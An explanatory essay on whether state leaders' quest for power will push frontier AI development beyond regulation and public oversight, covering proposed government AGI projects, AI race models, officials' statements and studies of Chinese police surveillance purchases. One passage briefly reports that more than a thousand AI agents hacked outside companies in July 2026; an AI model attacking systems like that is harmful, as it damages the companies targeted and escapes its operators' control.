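# Whether state leaders' pursuit of power will drive frontier AI development without regulation or public oversight

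## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Examples include OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, which can write, program and carry out research tasks. Some people argue that state leaders will drive the development of these models to gain power over rival states and over their own citizens, and that this development will happen without regulation or public oversight. State leaders here are heads of government and the few officials who can control money, agencies and secrecy rules.

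The argument combines a claim about what leaders want with claims about what legal exemptions and secrecy let them do. Either part could be true without the other.

### Who builds frontier AI, and where governments come in

Private companies train nearly all frontier models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought governance could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because hardly anyone else can afford to train these models. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2. Belfield thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030, in a data centre that would use as much electricity as a city of a million people, for a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. A rich state could afford that, which is one reason to expect states to step in.

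*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues instead that costs are falling. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent under $6 million to train a model that matched OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model of the time. If Grogan is right, a government doesn't need a giant project. It can run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, on its own machines, where no vendor can withdraw it.

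For now, company executives make the decisions. The White House has linked its Genesis Mission, a federal AI initiative, to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In an October 2026 column, *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI Is Not the New 'Manhattan Project'"), Tooze objects that the main actors are now businessmen rather than scientists, soldiers or officials. He traces this to the shift of research budgets from the public to the private sector after the Cold War. Companies can even supply resources to the state. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that several developers have committed computing power worth $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission.

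A government can be a developer, a customer or a regulator of frontier AI. It is a developer when it trains frontier models itself or owns the project that does, though the public record contains no American example so far. It is a customer when it buys access to models that companies have trained, or pays to have them adapted. It does this through procurement, the process of choosing, contracting for and paying for goods and services. For instance, Anthropic's Claude was available in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret cloud regions by November 2024, according to Grogan. A government is a regulator when it decides which binding rules, if any, private developers must follow.

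### Regulation, internal rules and two kinds of oversight

Regulation means binding rules that someone other than the regulated body can enforce. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, meets this definition. It required companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used in training) to notify the government and disclose their safety test results. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls the order the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development, and notes that it didn't specify which tests companies had to run. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. In September 2026, American developers agreed with the White House to embed outside evaluators in their labs. That accord is voluntary, so it falls outside the definition. Townhall praises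 it partly because it avoids years of rulemaking.

Internal rules are directives and memos that an agency writes for itself. They can be strict, but the agency can change or ignore them without going through a court or legislature. The safety frameworks that AI companies publish are a private counterpart. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each chose how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) could grow before new evaluations were due. In 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's framework called for them at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

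Public oversight is scrutiny whose findings citizens can read and act on, through legislatures, auditors, courts, the press or elections. Closed oversight is scrutiny by people cleared to see secrets, such as inspectors general and members of intelligence committees, and its findings mostly stay secret.

A programme can have some of these and lack others. Hastings-Woodhouse's own blueprint, for example, describes a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model. At least one check would therefore rest on a statute, although the board would be part of the project's leadership. The project would also have many internal rules, including reporting triggers, pause protocols and a channel for dissent. Internal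 auditors and a separate risk team would provide closed oversight. But reports of dangerous capabilities would go only to the leadership, the auditors and the risk team, so even a careful project could leave the public uninformed.

### The argument in five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Leaders seek to gain and keep power (the motive premise).
2. Frontier AI serves that end (the usefulness premise).
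3. Leaders will therefore pay for frontier AI or speed it up (the spending premise).
4. National security status frees it from regulation (the exemption premise). The usual device is a national security exemption, a clause that takes military, defence or intelligence uses out of a law's reach.
5. Secrecy frees it from public oversight (the secrecy premise), for instance because a model runs on a classified network, a government computer system cleared for secret information, where outside researchers cannot examine what it does.

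How much of this the conclusion requires depends on the role the state plays.

| Premise | State as developer | State as customer | State as regulator that declines to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Required | Required | Required, as the reason for inaction |
| Usefulness | Required | Required | Required |
| Spending | Required: the state funds the project | Required: purchases must change what companies train | Only the "speed it up" half |
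| Exemption | Required | Required, and must cover training as well as use | Not required |
| Secrecy | Required | Required, and must cover training as well as use | Required only for the claim about oversight; company secrecy could do the same work |

If a company trains a model for millions of commercial users, under whatever law binds it, and an army then buys access, the army's use may be secret and exempt from regulation, but the training remains as regulated and as visible as it was before. Military use without oversight therefore doesn't establish that AI development happens without oversight, unless the exemption also covers the developer or military orders shape what the developer builds.

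The argument in the regulator column needs fewer premises, because no exemption is necessary where no rule exists. But leaders decline to regulate for many reasons, including lobbying, faith in markets and a deadlocked legislature, so inaction supports the claim only if the pursuit of power explains it. An unregulated company also still faces reporters, lawsuits and congressional hearings, so the absence of regulation doesn't by itself mean there is no public oversight.

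### Predictions and proposals of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, makes the boldest prediction. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his book-length *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he forecasts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls this a description of what will happen whether anyone likes it or not. He doesn't think it requires literal nationalisation. The labs might "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

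His reasons only partly match the five premises. He expects the state to step in because startups can't keep Chinese spies out, because no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and because regulation would be too slow for the crisis he foresees. He does not cite a leader's appetite for power. He also disagrees with the claim on secrecy. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, says that the country probably should not repeat this, and suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials.

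Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that the forecast of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. By late 2026, Aschenbrenner's predictions had a mixed record. He had expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems by itself, and a sombre mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027. According to Townhall, more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies in July 2026. In October, President Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". One commentator, in the Italian daily Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica*, compares this to Roosevelt's decision to give the atomic bomb to the army and interprets it as shutting Congress out, at least for now. The labs had not merged by November 2026, when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described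 Meta and Anthropic as competitors and quoted members of Congress demanding legislation.

The best-known proposal comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to submit the report. The recommendation includes two specific measures. One would give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The other would direct the secretary of defense to grant a "DX rating", a priority status for government orders, to items that AI development needs. Neither measure carries a condition on safety or oversight.

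Despite the wartime language, this is close to the customer role on a very large scale. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to run on contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. When Axios asked whether a race to AGI called for stronger regulation, his colleague Randall Schriver said that the lack of it did not concern him at that point and that complacency while China surged ahead would concern him more. This is evidence for the spending premise and for a willingness to let regulation wait, but the motive Schriver gives is fear of a rival.

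Grogan makes the broadest historical claim in a March 2026 preprint. He writes that every dual-use technology (one with civilian and military uses) that materially changed state power came under government authority "in national security applications", and that AI will too. His cases are nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography. He expects a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified track that the public can neither see nor govern, a prediction that combines the exemption premise and the secrecy premise. In his account, the split follows from the nature of the technology without anyone having to plan it, so his argument doesn't depend on the motive premise.

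The words "in national security applications" narrow the claim considerably. Governments control military uses of a technology almost by definition, and this is little evidence of who controls the technology itself. The civilian internet, for example, runs alongside the government's classified networks. By Grogan's own account, cryptography spread beyond the reach of regulators despite their demands. His nuclear example is a poor guide to a technology that began in private hands because, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* stresses, the US government started and ran the bomb project.

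### The case against one

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fully accept the usefulness premise. They think superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could give one state control over all others and make a surveillance regime unshakable. They still oppose a Manhattan-style project because of how they expect rivals to respond.

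*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a US project to build superintelligence would gather chips and top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals, in a desert compound visible to satellites. The United States might then use the technology to dictate terms to China, or lose control of it, and either outcome would threaten China's survival. China would therefore act first, with cyberattacks on the training runs or, at the extreme, strikes on the data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says the leading AI powers are already in it.

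If the paper is right, a leader who wants power has a reason not to pursue the project, so the spending premise fails when the state develops AI itself, though it still holds when the state buys AI from companies. The threat of sabotage deters a state much more from building a single visible compound than from signing contracts spread over commercial data centres, and the paper also urges states to adopt AI-enabled weapons. Its proposal offers the public little, since the scrutiny it depends on comes from foreign intelligence services.

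There are also practical objections to a national project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that data centres built from today's components could contain Chinese sabotage devices. It adds that Taiwan does most of the chip fabrication and packaging, and that moving these supply chains to the US would take years.

A government AI project could have motives other than a leader's pursuit of power, and it would not necessarily reduce oversight. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the state to take over the companies so that oligarchs do not hold a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such proposals from a free-market position. Belfield prefers a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, which he thinks could be more legitimate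 and less open to misuse than a project run by one state or by Big Tech.

The legal form of state control also matters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalisation, a separate state project and a public-private partnership, and raises the question of how a partnership might slide into full state ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a less visible route, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Read literally, the Act could let the president cut off chips to every rival project without nationalising any company, though she notes that experts dispute whether this would work in practice without Congress or the courts.

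### What would count against each premise

Almost anything a politician does can be interpreted as a bid for power, so the premise about motive must be more precise before it can be tested. A more precise version is that leaders will not accept limits they could avoid. A leader who signs a law that binds the military's own AI, lets a court enforce it and obeys it even when that is to their disadvantage would count against this premise. So would records showing that a leader made a decision out of fear of attack and that the desire for dominance played no part. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that states compete because of this need for security, although power over a rival and safety from a rival are hard to tell apart in practice.

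The premise that frontier AI is useful to state leaders would fail if older or narrower systems did the same work for armies and police, since leaders would then have no special reason to want frontier models. It would also weaken if leaders came to see these models as a threat to themselves, either because people could lose control of the models or because an AI company executive could become more powerful than the president.

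Budgets, contracts and delivery dates are the relevant records for the spending premise. If companies would train the same models at the same speed without any government orders, leaders are benefiting from the development but not driving it. A government that made companies slow down would be even stronger evidence that leaders are not driving it.

Statutes and court rulings can support or undermine the premise that military AI is exempt from regulation. A single court judgment that binds a military AI programme would weaken the premise. If an exemption covers military use but the developer remains subject to ordinary law, the premise is true only of use.

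Strong evidence against the secrecy premise would be cases where an audit, leak or lawsuit exposed a secret programme early enough for citizens to change it. Disclosure decades later is only weak evidence. If oversight behind closed doors stopped a bad programme, that would refute the statement that nobody watches these programmes, but not the statement that the public can't watch them.

Much of this evidence is missing for closed states, and its absence proves nothing either way. If outsiders can't read China's military AI budget, for example, they can't infer from that whether China has a secret frontier project.

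## Rivalry between states as a reason to race

A leader who does not want to dominate anyone may still speed up AI development out of fear. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. A state that feels unsafe takes a step to protect itself. Its rival can see the step but not the intention behind it, and most protective steps would also help in an attack. The rival therefore arms too, which seems to confirm the first state's fears, and both states end up better armed but no safer.

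Computer chips are a current example. In November 2026, the United States tightened its limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China and moved against Chinese companies that rent computing power in third countries, according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. The US government says national security requires these measures. Chinese leaders may see them as an attempt to keep China weak, and the measures give China another reason to make its own chips, which would in turn alarm the United States.

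Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect advanced AI to make the dilemma worse. States can count planes and missiles, but AI is much harder to count, and even experts measure its abilities imprecisely. Two governments can therefore disagree about who is ahead. A lead might also grow very quickly if AI systems start to improve themselves. Some analysts fear that the leading state could then disarm a rival by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon replies that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues answer that fear of being disarmed could by itself make states quick to use force in a crisis.

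Leaders who fear a rival state and leaders who want to dominate it often have reason to choose the same policy, since the surest protection against a rival is to be stronger. But if someone offers a verified limit that leaves both sides equal, a leader who only wants safety should accept it, while one who wants dominance should refuse.

### How a race wears down safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early and much-cited model of an AI race. It works as follows.

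1. There are n teams, and each wants to build the first powerful AI.
2. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
3. Each team chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
4. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
5. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
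6. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Enmity, e, is 0 when a team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, all teams are in the same position. The task is to find a safety level s that no team wants to abandon while the others keep to it (a Nash equilibrium). At this level, each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

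The cut helps in races the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε. The chance of such a race is ε/μ, however many rivals there are. Winning is worth s to the team, because its AI works with probability s, while losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × se/μ.

The cut hurts in races that the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. In those races it adds ε to the chance of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which means se/μ = 1/n, and therefore

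s = μ/(ne)

Safety can't exceed 1, so every team chooses s = 1 when μ is at least ne. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula.

With μ = 1, two full enemies (e = 1) choose s = 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Five full enemies choose 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. Two half-enemies (e = 0.5) choose 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1 and take no risk. So whether rivalry makes the teams reckless depends on how many there are and how much each hates to lose.

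Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability will gamble if it is weak, because it can't win otherwise. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team looks at its lead over the second and chooses s equal to that lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A close second therefore makes the leader careless. With μ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

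| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full enemies | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five full enemies | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two half-enemies | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Rivals who are only half enemies are perfectly safe in ignorance, but face close to an even chance of disaster once they know more. Armstrong and colleagues don't simply recommend secrecy, though, because it can destroy the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

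*Racing to the Precipice* (2013) described ignorance about capabilities as close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals can measure the gap this well, the real situation has moved towards the 2013 paper's public case, in which every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader now has a close rival.

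### Where governments differ from the model's teams

The teams in this model have to race. They can't sabotage a rival or sign a treaty, and no voters or legislature can cut off their funding.

Without a treaty, two full enemies at s = 0.5 each expect a payoff of 0.25 (a half chance of winning times a half chance that the AI works). If both promised complete safety and kept their word, each would expect 0.5. But a team that secretly cut its safety to about 0.82 would expect about 0.54, so the agreement is fragile unless each side can check on the other. Rendall and colleagues ask whether anyone could verify an agreement to restrict superintelligence and whether states would accept the monitoring. They also expect better algorithms to eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

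Safety also depends heavily on enmity (e). With two teams, μ = 1 and no information, safety falls below 1 only if e is above 0.5. A leader who fears losing control of AI more than losing the race has an e below 1, and a strong enough fear would bring it under 0.5. Leaders may not fear losing control that much. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory.

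The value of e also doesn't show why a leader hates to lose. An ambitious leader and a frightened one with the same e choose the same s, so the model isn't evidence that leaders race because they want power.

In more recent models, players can adjust over time. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), study two firms that share a risk of disaster. If the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels, either can happen. If the hazard is high, a joint slowdown is an equilibrium but racing is not. Shared danger can end a race even between players who dislike each other, as long as both believe in the danger. Hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain, whereas in the 2013 model ignorance of capabilities made everyone safer. The results probably differ because players who can see each other's progress can respond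 when one of them speeds up.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs competing for a commercial prize. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power each lab may use for research would extend this to 69 months. In the main scenario, racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, compared with about 4% under the common rule. Removing the contest for the prize first, before anything else, closes over 90% of that gap. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, this step closes 69% of the gap.

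These numbers come from a scenario and are not estimates. Gan also set the strength of competition to make the labs race as fast as the scenario assumed, so the model can't prove that competition causes that speed. But in the model, the hope of commercial leadership is enough to make labs race without any head of state involved, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them. A government could impose such a rule on its own companies but not on a rival state's, so its leader would still have to worry about foreign labs.

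### What leaders say about being first

As he took charge of the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, Jay Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." According to India TV's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to ensure US maintains lead in AI*, he added that coming second would increase the risks, particularly from adversaries, and that being first would help the United States deal with them. On CNBC, he had already rejected a pause, arguing that it made no sense to back away while other countries went on. In the same interview, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he promised to promote the technology and its safety together, as the country once did with aviation. Two weeks later he named Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors alongside China and said, "We need to stay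 ahead of them," according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

President Trump talks more about leadership than about danger. He wants America to continue to "lead the World in Super Intelligence", his name for AI (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). He has also said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). In late September he said he didn't want to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*), although the two governments had just agreed on an AI safety channel. By 19 November his position had softened a little. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff,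 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

Democrats in office had similar worries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios journalists on their background conversations with President Biden's senior officials. By this account, the officials cared about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead. These remarks deserve slightly more weight than speeches because the officials weren't speaking in public, though they knew they were talking to reporters.

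This evidence shows only what officials say their motives are. Any official who wants money or light rules for AI has a reason to call it self-defence, and an ambitious government could have said what Clayton said as easily as a frightened one. Trump's wish to lead the world goes further than safety strictly requires, but a state that distrusts every agreement might see a permanent lead as its only protection.

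For China, the most useful text is a summary of what Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, in April 2025. The state news agency Xinhua published it. In the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi wants China to "win superiority in the field of AI". The newsletter Sinocism uses the milder "gain the advantage", and Cao (2025), in *Xi urges sound AI advancement*, a report in the state-run China Daily, uses "first-mover advantage" and "competitive edge" in its subheading. The English versions differ in strength, but in all of them Xi wants China to be ahead.

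Most of the summary is practical. Xi calls for Chinese-made chips and basic software, the use of AI in science and industry, and innovation led by companies. He also warns of unprecedented risks and calls for faster lawmaking, early-warning systems and emergency plans to keep AI controllable. The summary does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

Xi puts more emphasis on cooperation when he speaks to foreigners. In July 2026 he announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xiong (2026) describes as a public good in the Xinhua article *Riding the wave of innovation*. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, Xi (2026) offered business leaders in Shenzhen partnerships in science and deeper cooperation on AI. The next day, according to Xinhua, he told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control.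 This need not contradict what he told the Politburo, where he also called for early global rules and for China to take the initiative in AI governance, because a country that helps write the rules can shape them to suit itself.

Outsiders know little more than this about the April session. The Xinhua report is the most extensive public account of it, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford-hosted discussion among China specialists.

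### Whether there is an arms race at all

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, calls the US-China race for dominance largely a fiction. He argues that stronger versions of the story circulate almost only in the West, and that the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They note that Washington let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be surprising if the US government were racing. They suspect that technology companies, which do much of the lobbying, exaggerate the Chinese threat because they profit from it.

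Some of this evidence is already dated. The export rules of November 2026 tightened controls that Washington had loosened. The lack of visible secrecy proves little, since outsiders wouldn't see a well-kept secret. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner makes a serious argument that the United States should race, because a healthy lead would let it spend some of that lead on extra safety work at the critical moment, making the country safer. The choice then resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They think the prize may be smaller than it looks and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race,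 so restraint can be in a state's own interest. With Rendall, they add that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China refrains from a preventive attack and Washington actually spends its lead on safety, for which they see little concern in the Trump administration.

Part of the disagreement over whether the US and China are in an AI race arises because people use "race" for two different contests. Companies are clearly competing to build better models. It is less clear whether both governments are trying to reach AGI first, because the public evidence about Beijing's aims is inconclusive.

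Belief in a race can affect regulation even if the race isn't real. Abiri studies how people use the race as an argument against rules, and sets aside whether it exists. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri argues that giving up regulation makes strategic sense only if a lead in AI lasts, if rules slow companies down, and if the extra speed makes the country safer on balance. He thinks all three assumptions are false, and his main evidence against the first is the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models.

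Appeals to rivalry between states don't always succeed. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose the race to China without the ban. The House of Representatives passed it, but it never became law.

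## Holding power at home as a reason to buy AI

AI may also help leaders keep domestic rivals out of office. The best-known general account of how leaders hold on to power is selectorate theory. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2005) illustrates the theory with cases from ancient Sparta to Vichy France and tests it against statistics from many countries. The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in power above all else, so it can't prove that they do, but it predicts what leaders with this motive will spend money on.

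### How many supporters a leader needs

*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) divides a country into its residents, selectorate, winning coalition and leader. The selectorate is everyone with a real say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader can't do without. In a democracy, the selectorate is the voters and the coalition is roughly half of them. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the coalition its central committee.

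A leader can reward the coalition with private goods, such as cash or jobs, which only its members receive, or with public goods, such as clean water or national defence, which benefit everyone. Suppose a leader has 1,000 units of money, enough to provide clean water worth 5 units to each resident. A coalition of ten generals would rather split the money and take 100 units each, but a coalition of a million voters would prefer the water, since splitting the money would give them only 0.001 units each. In this example, cash buys more loyalty than water when the coalition has fewer than 200 members.

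The size of the selectorate matters too. A challenger has to lure away some of the leader's supporters but can't credibly promise to keep them afterwards. If the coalition has W members and the selectorate has S, a defector's chance of a lasting place under the new leader is W/S. In a party of a million whose leader needs 1,000 supporters, that chance is one in a thousand. In a democracy it is about one in two. The leader survives as long as

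v(g) + u(z) + [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − W/S) × u(z) ≥ v(ĝ) + u(ẑ)

Here v(g) and u(z) are the value to a supporter of the leader's public and private goods, and the right-hand side is the best the challenger can offer now. The longest term on the left-hand side is the value of the future private goods that a defector risks losing. It depends on δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much people care about the future. When W/S is tiny, this risk is large, so the leader can give supporters less than a challenger offers and still keep them. This advantage is much smaller for democratic leaders, who last about half as long in office as autocrats, according to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith.

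The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that senior figures in autocracies often have power of their own, which they would keep if the leader fell. That would make them less loyal than the formula implies.

People outside the coalition can still revolt, and free assembly and a free press make a revolt more likely to succeed by helping people organise. But these freedoms also make people more productive, so a leader who suppresses them loses tax revenue. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's statistical tests, governments with plenty of income from oil or foreign aid tended to respond to the threat of revolution by cutting such freedoms, while governments without that income tended to expand them and become more democratic.

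### What this implies for spending on AI

The theory predates modern AI, but it fairly clearly implies that surveillance AI makes repression cheaper for autocrats. If the police can identify a protest's organisers, the leader can prevent a revolt without shutting down the internet or the trains, and can keep collecting taxes. The theory therefore predicts that autocrats will pay well for such systems, especially after unrest, and that they will resist independent audits, because open government helps people organise.

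A democratic leader should prefer AI that benefits many voters, such as in health care or defence. Rules that protect people from AI are also a public good, so voters may reward a leader who passes them. But this incentive does little to protect people who cannot vote. Time in office may also matter. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita find in *Political Life Cycles* that, for a given coalition size, longer-serving leaders provide fewer public goods and shift spending towards private ones.

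Buying a surveillance system is, by itself, weak evidence of a government's motive. Catching burglars is a public good, so a mayor in a democracy and a party secretary in an autocracy may buy the same cameras, and either may give the contract to a friend. The timing of the purchase is better evidence, because a government that wants political control should buy after protests.

### Unrest and facial recognition in China

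In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested this using Chinese police purchases of facial recognition. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a global news database. They matched these with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms. This gave them 28,023 contracts between those firms and public security agencies, which include the police, border control and some "smart city" offices.

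The study compared each prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something usually varies), purchases of facial recognition in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, and purchases of high-resolution cameras rose by more than 0.4.

This pattern could arise without unrest causing the purchases. New surveillance might provoke protests, or a boom might bring both protests and larger police budgets. Beraja and colleagues found that purchases were only slightly higher before unrest and jumped in the quarter after it. They also used the weather as a natural experiment. When there is unrest somewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a given prefecture join in, but the police are unlikely to buy software because of a storm last quarter. An algorithm chose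 the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations, which left the researchers less room to pick convenient ones. Unrest predicted from the weather also led to more purchases, with an effect of 0.35 to 0.38.

The larger figure deserves some caution. Weather alone doesn't predict local unrest well, so the method depends on combining it with news of unrest elsewhere. The estimate also varies with how the algorithm randomly splits the data. Across 100 random starting points, the median was 0.24, close to the simpler estimate.

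It is harder to test whether the systems worked, because the police bought most where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether past purchases weakened the effect of weather that usually goes with unrest. An extra standard deviation of past purchases reduced that effect by about a quarter, though this result is only weakly significant in the simplest version of the test. Facial recognition combined with cameras reduced the effect by at least half, while cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from the police systems rather than a general enthusiasm for technology.

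Beraja and colleagues then examined how the contracts affected the firms. They called a contract politically motivated if a public security agency signed it after a quarter with above-median unrest. The table shows how many extra software products a firm released in the two years after its first such contract.

| Type of software | Extra products after the contract | Extra products compared with firms that won other government contracts in similar places | Same comparison, adjusted for firm size and contract value |
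|---|---|---|---|
| All software | 10.7 | 9.8 | 4.0 (not significant) |
| For government | 3.5 | 2.2 (weakly significant) | −0.1 (not significant) |
| For commercial customers | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.0 (not significant) |

Firms' output showed no unusual rise before they won contracts, which suggests that the contracts did not simply go to firms that were about to grow. The comparison with other government contracts also removes the effect of benefits that any public contract brings, such as useful connections. The adjusted estimates are weaker, though Beraja and colleagues argue that the adjustment removes too much, because a contract's value is one of the ways it helps a firm. When they used the weather to identify places with unrest, the adjusted effects on all software and on commercial software were significant. Winning firms also became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to export.

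This is the best available evidence that a wish for political control can lead governments to fund AI development, but it doesn't show what national leaders want. The main analysis leaves out contracts with the central and provincial governments, so the buyers are local officials. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they infer these officials' motive from timing. They also caution against reading their results as proof that China's stability rests mainly on AI or that its AI innovation comes mainly from repression.

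The researchers found the contracts in a database that China's finance ministry maintains, so governments do not always pursue AI in secret. Outsiders could see much of what the police bought, but Chinese citizens had no election or independent court in which to use that information.

### What firms gain from police data

A police contract brings a firm money and contacts as well as data. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tried to isolate the effect of the data. They reason that a firm can use the same data, or an algorithm trained on it, for both a police system and a shop's security system, but an engineer can't work on both at once. A government contract could therefore help or hurt a firm's commercial business.

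The study compared firms that had all won public security contracts. A contract counted as data-rich if the local government had already bought more high-resolution cameras than the median prefecture. Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products than firms with data-poor ones. The firms with data-rich contracts also produced more government software.

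Reverse causation here would mean that police in places with many cameras picked firms that were already about to grow quickly. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found no difference in output between the two groups before the contracts. They also controlled for each firm's age, capital and earlier output, and found that access to capital, reputation and local connections did not explain the result. Firms did get better at handling large datasets, but controlling for this barely changed the estimate.

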